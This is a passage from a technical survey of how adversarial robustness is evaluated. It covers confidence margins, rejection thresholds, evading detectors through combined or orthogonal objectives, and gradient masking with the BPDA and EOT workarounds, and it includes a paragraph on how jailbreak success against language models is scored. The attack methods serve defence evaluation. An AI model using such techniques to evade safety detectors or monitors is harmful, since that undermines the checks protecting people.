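If the target class's logit leads every other logit by at least κ, the target is at least exp(κ) times as probable as any other class. This factor is about 148 for κ = 5 and about 485 million for κ = 20. Softmax confidence rounds to 100% at both κ = 20 and κ = 40, so the gap between the logits is more useful for comparing very confident errors.

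The same κ can be a large margin on one model and a small one on another, because logits have no common scale. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another network of the same design. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. A κ of 20 would therefore be enormous for the first network and small for the second.

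### How confidence affects transfer

Carlini and Wagner tested whether confident errors transfer better by training two networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits. They made adversarial examples on one network, with the confidence parameter κ set between 0 and 40, and tried them on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly until κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, examples still transferred, but κ had to reach 40 for all of them to do so.

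They proposed this as a general test for defences. The evaluator makes high-confidence examples on an undefended model and checks whether they also fool the defended one. The test doesn't need the defended model's gradients, so it works even if the defence hides them. Carlini and colleagues later added a similar test to their checklist and advised choosing a source model as similar as possible to the defended one.

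Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They counted only images that both networks classified correctly, which removes the problem of initial errors. These are the results for one network design, ResNet18, trained with stochastic gradient descent:

| Attack | Share that transferred | Average Euclidean change | Average largest change to one value, in levels out of 255 |
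|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 2 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 5 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 | 22 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 89.9% | 1.41 | 8 |

The two attacks that stop near the boundary almost never transferred. Raising κ from 0 to 30 made transfer about twenty times as common, but it also made the Euclidean change more than five times as large, bringing it to twice the usual budget of 0.5. The most altered value moved by 22 levels on average, far above the common limit of 8. So an attacker can't raise κ freely if the threat model limits the change. PGD transferred slightly more often than the attack with κ = 30 and stayed within 8 levels, but its Euclidean change was even larger.

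The result for κ = 30 also depended on how the networks were trained. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained them with Adam, another algorithm, only 25% of these examples transferred, while the figure for PGD rose to 98%. The cause seems to be the network on which the attack runs. Examples made on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent fooled Adam-trained networks 88% of the time, but examples made on Adam-trained networks fooled the others only 15% of the time.

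The average Euclidean change for κ = 30 was 0.27 on the Adam-trained networks, compared with 0.99 on the others. The Adam-trained networks may produce larger logits, so that a lead of 30 takes a smaller change and means less. An evaluator who copies a value of κ from another paper should check what change it produces on the model being tested.

### The JPEG case

The JPEG defence from the previous section compresses images to discard fine detail, which can remove a small adversarial change. Compression also includes a rounding step that has no usable gradient. Pintor and colleagues tested the defence on a network also protected by an extra output layer that makes gradients misleading. They used 100 images and a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

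| Attack | Model on which the attack ran | Robust accuracy of the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Defended model | 85% |
| DeepFool | Model without compression | 74% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Undefended model | 51% |
| Auto-PGD, loss based on logit differences | Undefended model | 70% |
| PGD seeking confident errors, with approximated gradients | Defended model | 1% |

PGD had little success against the defended model because it could not compute useful gradients through the compression. DeepFool avoided this problem by attacking the model without compression, but it stopped as soon as the label changed, and most of its examples failed once the defended model compressed them. The last attack succeeded on all but one of the 100 images, though someone who saw only the first two results might conclude that compression is a fairly good defence.

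That attack seeks confident errors and also approximates the gradients of the compression and the extra layer, so the fall from 74% to 1% can't measure how much seeking confident errors helps on its own.

The two Auto-PGD results roughly indicate how much each change matters. Auto-PGD also continues past the boundary, but here Pintor and colleagues ran it without any approximation of the defence and transferred the results. Robust accuracy was 51% with one loss and 70% with the other, so going further than DeepFool helped, but was far from enough to break the defence. Most of the remaining fall in accuracy probably comes from attacking the complete model. This is only an estimate, because Auto-PGD and DeepFool differ in more than how confident the resulting misclassifications are meant to be.

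### The same choice in tests of language models

Tests of jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse, also need a success condition. The loosest is phrase matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to the attacker. They asked five people to rate 1,361 answers from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did on average. Their own method, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is, came within about 0.01 of the human average. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that there is still no universal standard. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation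 via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses phrase matching as its main measure because it is free and instant, and reports a language model's judgements alongside it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight methods on three models and found an average success rate of 68.3% by phrase matching and 26.8% when another language model judged the content. For one method the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. When they read 50 of that method's answers from one model, 31 merely restated the request, which is clearly not a successful attack. They had not validated their content judge independently, so 26.8% may not be the true rate either.

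## What changes when the model may refuse to answer?

When a model may refuse to answer, an attack succeeds only if the model accepts the altered input and also gets it wrong.

In the simplest method, the model refuses when its confidence is too low. Its confidence c(x) is its highest softmax probability on input x, and it answers only if c(x) ≥ τ, where τ (tau) is a rejection threshold the developer chooses. Other defences use a detector, a separate test that scores how suspicious each input looks.

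### Stopping too early

In the 1,000-feature linear model from earlier sections, a confidence threshold can make a defence look strong when the attack is weak. The model's logit is 2.5 − 50e after every feature changes by e in the harmful direction. Suppose the attack takes steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1, and the model refuses to answer whenever its confidence is below 90%.

| Step | Logit | Predicted label | Confidence | Model's decision |
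|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | right | 92% | accepts |
| 1 | 2.0 | right | 88% | refuses |
| 5 | 0 | tie | 50% | refuses |
| 6 | −0.5 | wrong | 62% | refuses |
| 9 | −2.0 | wrong | 88% | refuses |
| 10 | −2.5 | wrong | 92% | accepts |

An attack that stops when the label changes returns the input from step 6. The model refuses that input, so the evaluator counts it as a success for the defence. An attack that continues to step 10 finds an input within the same budget that the model accepts and misclassifies.

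The refusal threshold makes the attacker's task harder, raising the change needed to get a wrong answer from just above 0.05 to about 0.094. But the model also starts refusing at a change of only 0.006, where its answer would still have been right.

### Robust error with a threshold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, adapted the usual measure to models that can refuse. Ordinary robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Their version, for N test inputs xₙ with correct labels yₙ and predicted class f(x), is

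RErr(τ) = Σₙ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε, c(xₙ+δ) ≥ τ} 1[f(xₙ+δ) ≠ yₙ] / Σₙ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} 1[c(xₙ+δ) ≥ τ]

The numerator counts the inputs for which some allowed change leads to an accepted error. The denominator counts the inputs for which the model accepts at least one allowed version, possibly the unaltered one. If τ is zero, the model accepts everything and the formula gives the ordinary robust error.

Suppose an attacker can make the model give a wrong answer, rather than refuse, on 30 of 100 inputs. On another 60, the model answers at least one version of the input and never answers wrongly. On the last 10, it refuses every version. The thresholded robust error leaves out those 10, so it is 30/90, or 33%.

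A high enough threshold would make any model look safe, because the model would refuse nearly everything. Stutz and colleagues therefore choose τ so that the model still accepts 99% of the held-out images it classifies correctly, and they don't use any attacks to set it. If the model classifies 900 held-out images correctly, it may refuse at most nine of them.

Many papers on detectors instead report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean input. Stutz and colleagues avoid it because it also includes performance at thresholds that refuse a large share of good inputs, which is unacceptable in practice.

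### Training a model to be unsure

Ordinary adversarial training asks for a confident correct answer on every altered image. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method that Stutz and colleagues proposed, asks for less confidence as the change grows, so that a threshold can catch the altered image. The training target mixes the correct label with an even spread over all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

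λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, a change that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target probability of about 41% for the correct class. At half the budget, the target is about 10% for every class. This training is meant to make the network also give low confidence on kinds of change it was not trained on.

A model that may refuse to answer needs a different attack, because the usual one raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose an attack has pushed that probability down to 5%, for a loss of 3.0. The loss is the same whether the other nine classes share the remaining 95% equally or one wrong class has all of it, but the model refuses in the first case, where each of the nine has less than 11%, and gives a wrong answer in the second.

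Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class:

maximise max_{k ≠ y} p_k(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Their version of PGD keeps a step only if it raises this objective, and otherwise reduces the step size. It runs for a fixed number of steps, up to 1,000, even after it finds a wrong label, and returns the point with the highest objective.

A single attack run often missed errors that other runs found. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they used seven attacks with 84 runs in total. The best single run produced a thresholded robust error of 23.6% on their model, and combining all the runs raised it to 39.1%. For a model with ordinary adversarial training, the error rose from 52.1% to 56.0%.

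These are the results on CIFAR-10 when every model may refuse at its own 99% threshold. Both defended models trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Robust error, maximum norm 0.03 | Robust error, maximum norm 0.06 | Robust error, Euclidean norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
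| Adversarial | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

The confidence-calibrated model did somewhat worse than the adversarially trained one against the type of attack used in training. But it had much lower error on unaltered images and was more resistant to changes measured by Euclidean distance, which neither model had been trained on.

### A robust accuracy of 90%

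Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of Auto-PGD on Stutz and colleagues' model, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One version maximized the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximized a loss based on differences between logits. The model's robust accuracy was 90% against each.

The attacks still failed on all ten images tested without a limit on the size of the change. Any attack without a limit should eventually succeed, so these failures point to a problem with the attacks, and the 90% figure is not evidence that the model is robust.

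Stutz and colleagues had already caused far more errors by using attacks designed to produce confident errors. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) trained models by Stutz and colleagues' method and tested them with two attacks of this kind. An image survived an attack if the model accepted the original and classified it correctly, and either refused or correctly classified every altered copy. On CIFAR-10, 43.7% of images survived the attack of Stutz and colleagues, and 27.7% survived an attack that tried several step sizes. On SVHN, the figures were 64.1% and 45.3%.

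The 90% and 27.7% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models were separate copies and Chen and colleagues used a threshold that refused 5% of the clean images that were classified correctly on these datasets. But their own two figures for CIFAR-10 differ by 16 points, and only the attack changed between them.

### What does a refusal cost?

None of these measures penalizes the model for refusing an altered input. Chen and colleagues object that refusals can cause problems. If a self-driving car's classifier refuses to classify a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over.

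In one extreme case, a confidence-calibrated model for handwritten digits refused only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 0.4 failed on 75.5% of the digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 made the model refuse, so an attacker who only wanted to stop it from answering would need a twentieth of that budget.

To account for this, Chen and colleagues assign a loss between 0 and 1 to each refusal, depending on the size r of the change that caused it. They use two kinds:

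step loss: 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, otherwise 0

ramp loss: (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

An input's total robust loss is 1 if the attacker can cause an accepted error. Otherwise it is the largest refusal loss that the attacker can cause. The model's score is the average over all inputs.

In the linear example, a budget of 0.09 is too small to cause an accepted error, so the thresholded robust error on that input is zero. The model starts refusing at a change of 0.006, or 6.7% of the budget. The resulting loss is 0 under a step loss with α₀ = 0.05, 1 under a step loss with α₀ = 0.1, and 0.93 under a ramp loss with t = 1. The same model can therefore get the best or worst possible score on the same input, depending on how the loss treats refusals.

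Refusals do more harm in some applications than in others, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting robust error as a curve over α, a fraction of the perturbation budget. Refusing an input counts as an error if its perturbation is at most α times the budget, and is allowed if the perturbation is larger. Only refusals of unaltered inputs count as errors at α = 0, while all refusals do at α = 1, which gives the ordinary robust error.

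The table shows their total robust losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where lower is better.

| Defence | Step loss, α₀ = 0 | Step loss, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp loss, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Adversarial training with a consistency check | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

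The 1.000 means the attacker could cause either a wrong answer that the model doesn't refuse to give or a refusal that counts against the model on every test image. But a change of 5% of this budget is only 0.4 of a pixel level, which would be rounded away when the image is saved. So this figure shows how sensitive the model is rather than how easily someone could disable it in practice.

The consistency check in the last row is Chen and colleagues' own defence. Before answering, the model runs ten steps of PGD on the input, within a radius of about 1.4 pixel levels, and refuses if the label changes. This adds ten forward and backward passes per input.

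An attack on this defence has to find a wrong label that passes the check, so Chen and colleagues maximised the sum of the wrong class's log-probabilities at the altered input and at the point where the check ends. 57.4% of images survived this attack, compared with 60.7% under AutoAttack, which doesn't account for the check.

### When confidence gives an attack away

Higher confidence helps an adversarial example pass a confidence threshold, but it can hurt against a detector that uses the network's internal activations. The detector that Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) built in *SafetyNet* records which units in a late layer are active, converts this pattern to a simple code, and compares it with stored examples. They found that confident errors tend to produce more abnormal patterns, which makes them easier to detect. DeepFool's examples, which barely cross the decision boundary, were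 sometimes hard to detect.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a check on confidence. On CIFAR-10, the model also refused to answer if its second-highest probability was more than a quarter of its highest. This check rejected 7% of ordinary images and 63% of the DeepFool examples made to fool both the classifier and the detector.

If a model refuses to answer when its confidence is low or the input looks unusual, an attacker needs an ordinary-looking input that the model misclassifies with enough confidence. A minimum-norm attack may not reach the required confidence, and a maximum-confidence attack may make the input unusual enough to be rejected.

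Lu and colleagues also concluded that their system was very hard to defeat. That conclusion is weaker because they designed the detector to give attackers almost no gradient, so a gradient attack may fail even if adversarial examples exist.

The honeypot defence is another case where an attack can fool the classifier but not the detector. Its developers train hidden weak spots into a network to attract attacks, and a detector looks for the activations that these weak spots cause. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tried the fast gradient sign method on this defence in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector had an AUC of 0.994, so it could tell almost all the altered images from clean ones.

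### Putting the detector into the objective

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it along with the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers this way and got past all of them.

One of their methods treats refusal as an extra class. Let z₁, …, z_N be the classifier's logits, and let D(x) be a detector score that is positive if the detector flags the input. They define one more logit:

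z_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · max_i zᵢ

If the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the input. Suppose an altered cat picture has logits of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. If the detector score is 0.5, the extra logit is 4.5 and the combined model refuses. If the score is −0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 and the combined model answers "dog". The attacker can run an ordinary targeted attack on the combined model, with "dog" as the target.

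Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest successful change, so a useful detector should force it to make larger changes. The table compares an attack that ignores the detector with one designed to evade it.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attack ignored the detector | Average Euclidean change without the detector | Average Euclidean change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
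| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The detector network that reads inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. To catch 81% of those from a stronger attack, it had to flag 28% of natural images as well. Carlini and Wagner warn against testing a detector only with the fast gradient sign method, because most detectors that caught its examples failed against stronger attacks.

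The attacker doesn't always need the detector's weights. To test the extra-class defence, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on one half of the data and attacked a copy trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time and had to change the inputs only 4% more than the same kind of attack on undefended models.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One checked for unusual activity in directions along which natural images hardly vary. This worked on MNIST because the border pixels of its images are almost always zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

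An attack objective that includes the detector can still work poorly. The last detector in the table runs the network 30 times with random units switched off and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the extra-class method, but it still caught 60% of their examples. They traced the failure to the detector's score, which depends on probabilities instead of logits. This score can vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the size of the change to the input.

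They then dropped the detector score, fixed several random versions of the network, and searched for an image that all of them would assign to the target class. If every version agrees, the outputs hardly vary, so the detector is unlikely to flag the image. This attack succeeded on 98% of images. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector was fairly good.

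This was also the one defence that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10, attacks had to change the image about five times as much to get past it, though people still couldn't see the change.

### Fooling two models with one budget

Many attacks on detectors minimise a weighted sum, L(x) + λg(x), where L is the classifier's loss for the target label and g is the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that such an attack may push the detector's score far below the threshold, which brings no further benefit, while the classifier still gives the right answer. The right weight λ is not known in advance, and a weight that works near the end of the search may not work at the start.

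Suppose an image has two pixels, the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest is u = (3, 4), and the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest is v = (−1, 0). With λ = 1, the combined step u + λv is (2, 4), which raises the detector's score. With λ = 10, it is (−7, 4), which moves the classifier back towards the right answer. With λ = 3, it is (0, 4), which lowers the classifier's loss without changing the detector's score, but the best weight may be different after the next step.

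Bryniarski and colleagues propose two ways to avoid choosing a weight. In the selective version, each step follows u if the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, and v otherwise. If the two directions conflict, the attack can go back and forth because each step undoes part of the one before.

The orthogonal version removes the conflict. Before following u, it subtracts the part of u that lies along v:

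step = u − (u · v / ‖v‖₂²) · v

In the example, this gives (0, 4) without needing a weight. On steps that target the detector, the attack swaps u and v. If the step is small enough, progress on one goal then leaves the other almost unchanged.

The experiments covered four published detectors, with thresholds set to refuse 5% of clean images. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label with a perturbation of at most 0.01 in the maximum norm, about 2.6 pixel levels.

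| What the detector looks at | Attack success in the original paper | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations caused by honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Activations in dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Disagreement with a second, transformed classifier | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

At a budget of about 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Even if the defender was willing to refuse half of all clean images, the orthogonal version succeeded on 62% to 98% of attempts at that budget.

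For the detector in the last row, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network, so they tested the detector's features more than the exact published system. The second row shows that the orthogonal version isn't always better, and they advise against applying either version blindly to a new defence.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses adversarial attacks to train a detector. It describes the training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector to lower it. The exact worst-case change is too hard to compute, so training relies on approximate attacks such as PGD.

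### Two detectors tested again

An attack can also fail by getting stuck among inputs that the model refuses. Pintor and colleagues found this in the original test of deep neural rejection. This defence adds a rejection class to a trained network and calculates its score from several of the network's inner layers. An attack that only moves away from the correct class can end up in the rejection class, where the gradients may not lead it out.

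The original test used 50 steps of a PGD variant that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. Pintor and colleagues took more steps and changed the objective so that the attack no longer got trapped.

Pintor and colleagues also re-tested a defence by Yu and colleagues (2019), which checks how much the model's decision changes near an input. The full defence combines several detectors, but Pintor and colleagues tested only one. Here too, the original attack used raw gradients, which were too small to move the image far. Doubling the steps to 100 and using the gradients' sign fixed the attack.

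Both tests used 100 images and a budget of about 8/255, so one percentage point is one image.

| Attack | Robust accuracy of deep neural rejection | Robust accuracy of Yu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 75% | 77% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 2% | 3% |
| Auto-PGD, logit-ratio loss | 20% | 68% |
| Repaired attack | 3% | 1% |

Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss, used alone, would have put the second detector's robust accuracy at 68%. According to Pintor and colleagues, that attack could not avoid the model's refusals. The same algorithm with the cross-entropy loss reduced robust accuracy to 3%. A standard attack may therefore happen to work on a detector, but an evaluator can't count on it.

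### Is detecting easier than classifying?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting that something is wrong with an input is closely linked to classifying it correctly, even though detection might seem easier.

A model that may refuse to answer is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it answers correctly on x and either answers correctly or refuses on every input within ε of x. By the theorem, anyone with such a model can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2 on at least the same share of inputs. This holds for any distance metric, including those given by the maximum and Euclidean norms.

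The new classifier works as follows on a possibly altered input x′:

1. Run the original model on x′. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it refuses, search for any input z within ε/2 of x′ that the model accepts, and return the model's answer on z.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the original model is robust on x up to ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x′. If the model answers on x′, the answer is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If it refuses, the search is certain to find a point the model accepts, because x is such a point and lies within ε/2 of x′. If the search finds a different accepted point z, the model's answer there is also correct, because z is at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore at most ε from x.

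Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by finding the nearest valid message.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a model that refuses any input if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker could move x by at most ε to a point x′ where this model gives a wrong answer. The classifier would then give that wrong label everywhere within ε/2 of x′, including at the midpoint between x and x′. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right by assumption, so no such x′ exists.

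The new model refuses unaltered inputs that lie too close to a boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues' consistency check is a practical approximation of the same idea that replaces the complete search with a short PGD run.

The linear example is consistent with the factor of two. With the 90% threshold, the model accepts no wrong answers until the change reaches about 0.094. Without a threshold, the classifier gives the right label up to a change of 0.05, which is slightly more than half of that (0.047).

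The theorem's main limit is computation. The new classifier has to find an accepted input near x′ or prove that there is none, and this search may be intractable for deep networks. The theorem therefore doesn't supply a usable classifier, and it doesn't rule out an efficient detector for which no equally robust efficient classifier exists.

Tramèr argues that the result still matters because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers much more robust. The evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness, and the construction needs no additional data. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images stays far lower. This argument would be much weaker if someone found a way to gain robustness through heavy computation at inference.

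Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. A claim about a detector at distance ε should be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claims implied that a classifier far better than the best then known could be built. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of Euclidean size up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, while the best existing classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

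Proven robustness results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a model that could refuse to answer had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The same check would have raised doubts about the confidence-calibrated model's 90% score under Auto-PGD. If that score counts refusals as successes, it implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, while the best one in Tramèr's comparison had 79%. But the check would not have flagged deep neural rejection or Yu and colleagues' detector, because their original scores of 75% and 77% are just below 79%.

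## Why can a gradient attack fail on a model that is not robust?

Tramèr's check can show that a reported score is implausible, but not why the attack behind it failed. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

Training can cause gradient masking by accident, as one-step adversarial training does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence's design can cause it. Part of the model may have no useful derivative, randomness may make any single gradient unrepresentative, or the gradient may become extremely small or large as it passes back through a long computation.

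### Parts with no useful derivative

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) before the classifier receives the image. Pixel values of 0.61 and 0.611 both become 0.5. Because such small changes don't affect the output, the derivative of the rounding step is zero, and backpropagation returns a gradient of zero for the whole image. The fast gradient sign method then returns the original image, so the model looks robust.

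A larger change does affect the classifier's input. If the attacker adds 8/255, or about 0.031, the value becomes 0.641 and the defence rounds it to 0.75. If pixel values are spread evenly, only about an eighth of them are close enough to a threshold for this to happen, but the defence moves each of those about eight times as far as the attacker did, so on average the classifier's input changes as much as it would without the defence.

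The attacker only needs to know which way to push each pixel. Athalye and colleagues' repair, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. If the defence g changes images only a little, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input and has a derivative of 1:

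∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u, y), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and uses it to change the unprocessed one. Because this gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must use the real defence, or the attack targets a different model. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the defence with a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

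Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%.

When the same defence was combined with adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy of 80% fell to 30% under a stronger attack. Adversarial training without the encoding had a robust accuracy of 47%, so the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which did not prepare the model for the stronger one.

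Developers also use rounding for reasons other than defence. They often quantise networks, storing the numbers with fewer digits so that the networks run on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the resulting zero gradients give a false sense of security, because an attacker can make adversarial examples on a full-precision copy and use them against the quantised model.

### Randomness

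A randomised defence produces a different gradient on every run. In the 1,000-feature linear model from earlier sections, a signed step of 0.1 lowers the logit by 5, from 2.5 to −2.5. Suppose a defence adds noise to each gradient entry, with a standard deviation five times the entry's size. A single gradient then has the right sign for about 58% of the features, and the step lowers the logit by only 0.8. If the attacker averages 20 gradients, about 81% of the signs are right and the logit falls by 3.1, which is enough to change the label.

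This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be the random operation that the defence applies to the input. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all the random choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓE[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(tⱼ(x), y)

The attacker draws n new random choices at every step. If the attacker reuses a small fixed set instead, the attack may work only on those choices. This happened in the original test of a defence that randomly resizes each ImageNet photograph and pads its edges. The developers' strongest attack used a few fixed patterns and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by sampling patterns, which reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an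 attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in each layer. Its original evaluation used only a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, also reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

### Rough loss surfaces

Averaging over a model's random choices does nothing if the model makes none, but a model without randomness can still have a jagged loss, with slopes that change between almost identical images. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022), the attack averages gradients over m random points near the current iterate:

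(1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x + ηᵢ, y), with each ηᵢ drawn from a normal distribution

Averaging the gradients at m nearby points largely cancels bumps much narrower than the spread of the points, while keeping the broader slope. If the model is also random, the attacker can average over n random choices at each point, which takes m × n gradients per step.

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD. Smoothing lowered robust accuracy by between 1.4 and 21 percentage points. For k-winners-take-all, which has no randomness, robust accuracy fell from 48.2% to 30.7%. The true value is probably lower still, since Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack reduced robust accuracy to 9% on another network with this defence.

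### Defensive distillation

The softmax function can mask gradients when the logits are very large. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which produces such logits. During training, the distilled network divides its logits by a large constant before the softmax and learns larger logits to compensate. After training, the developer removes the division, so the softmax receives the large logits at full size.

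With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the gap G between the correct class's logit and the other one:

L = log(1 + exp(−G)), with slope dL/dG = −1 / (1 + exp(G))

| Gap G | Probability of the wrong class | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | −0.12 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | −2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

An attack that uses only the gradient's sign could in principle work with any nonzero gradient, however small. But 32-bit arithmetic can't store a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so when the gap between logits reaches 110, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Such gaps are plausible in a distilled network, since the logit total of 482 that Carlini and Wagner measured averages about 48 across the ten classes.

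An attacker can avoid this problem by lowering the logit gap G directly instead of raising the loss, since the slope is then the same at every gap. The attacker can also shrink the logits before the softmax. For example, dividing them by 100 turns a gap of 110 into 1.1, where the slope is easy to compute. Neither method changes which logit is highest for a given input, so the model's answers stay the same. For the same reason, multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant can't make it more robust.

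Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed this to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, roughly what the formula gives for a gap of 69. Papernot and McDaniel later reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of handwritten digits. Their later attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a revised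 version.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images:

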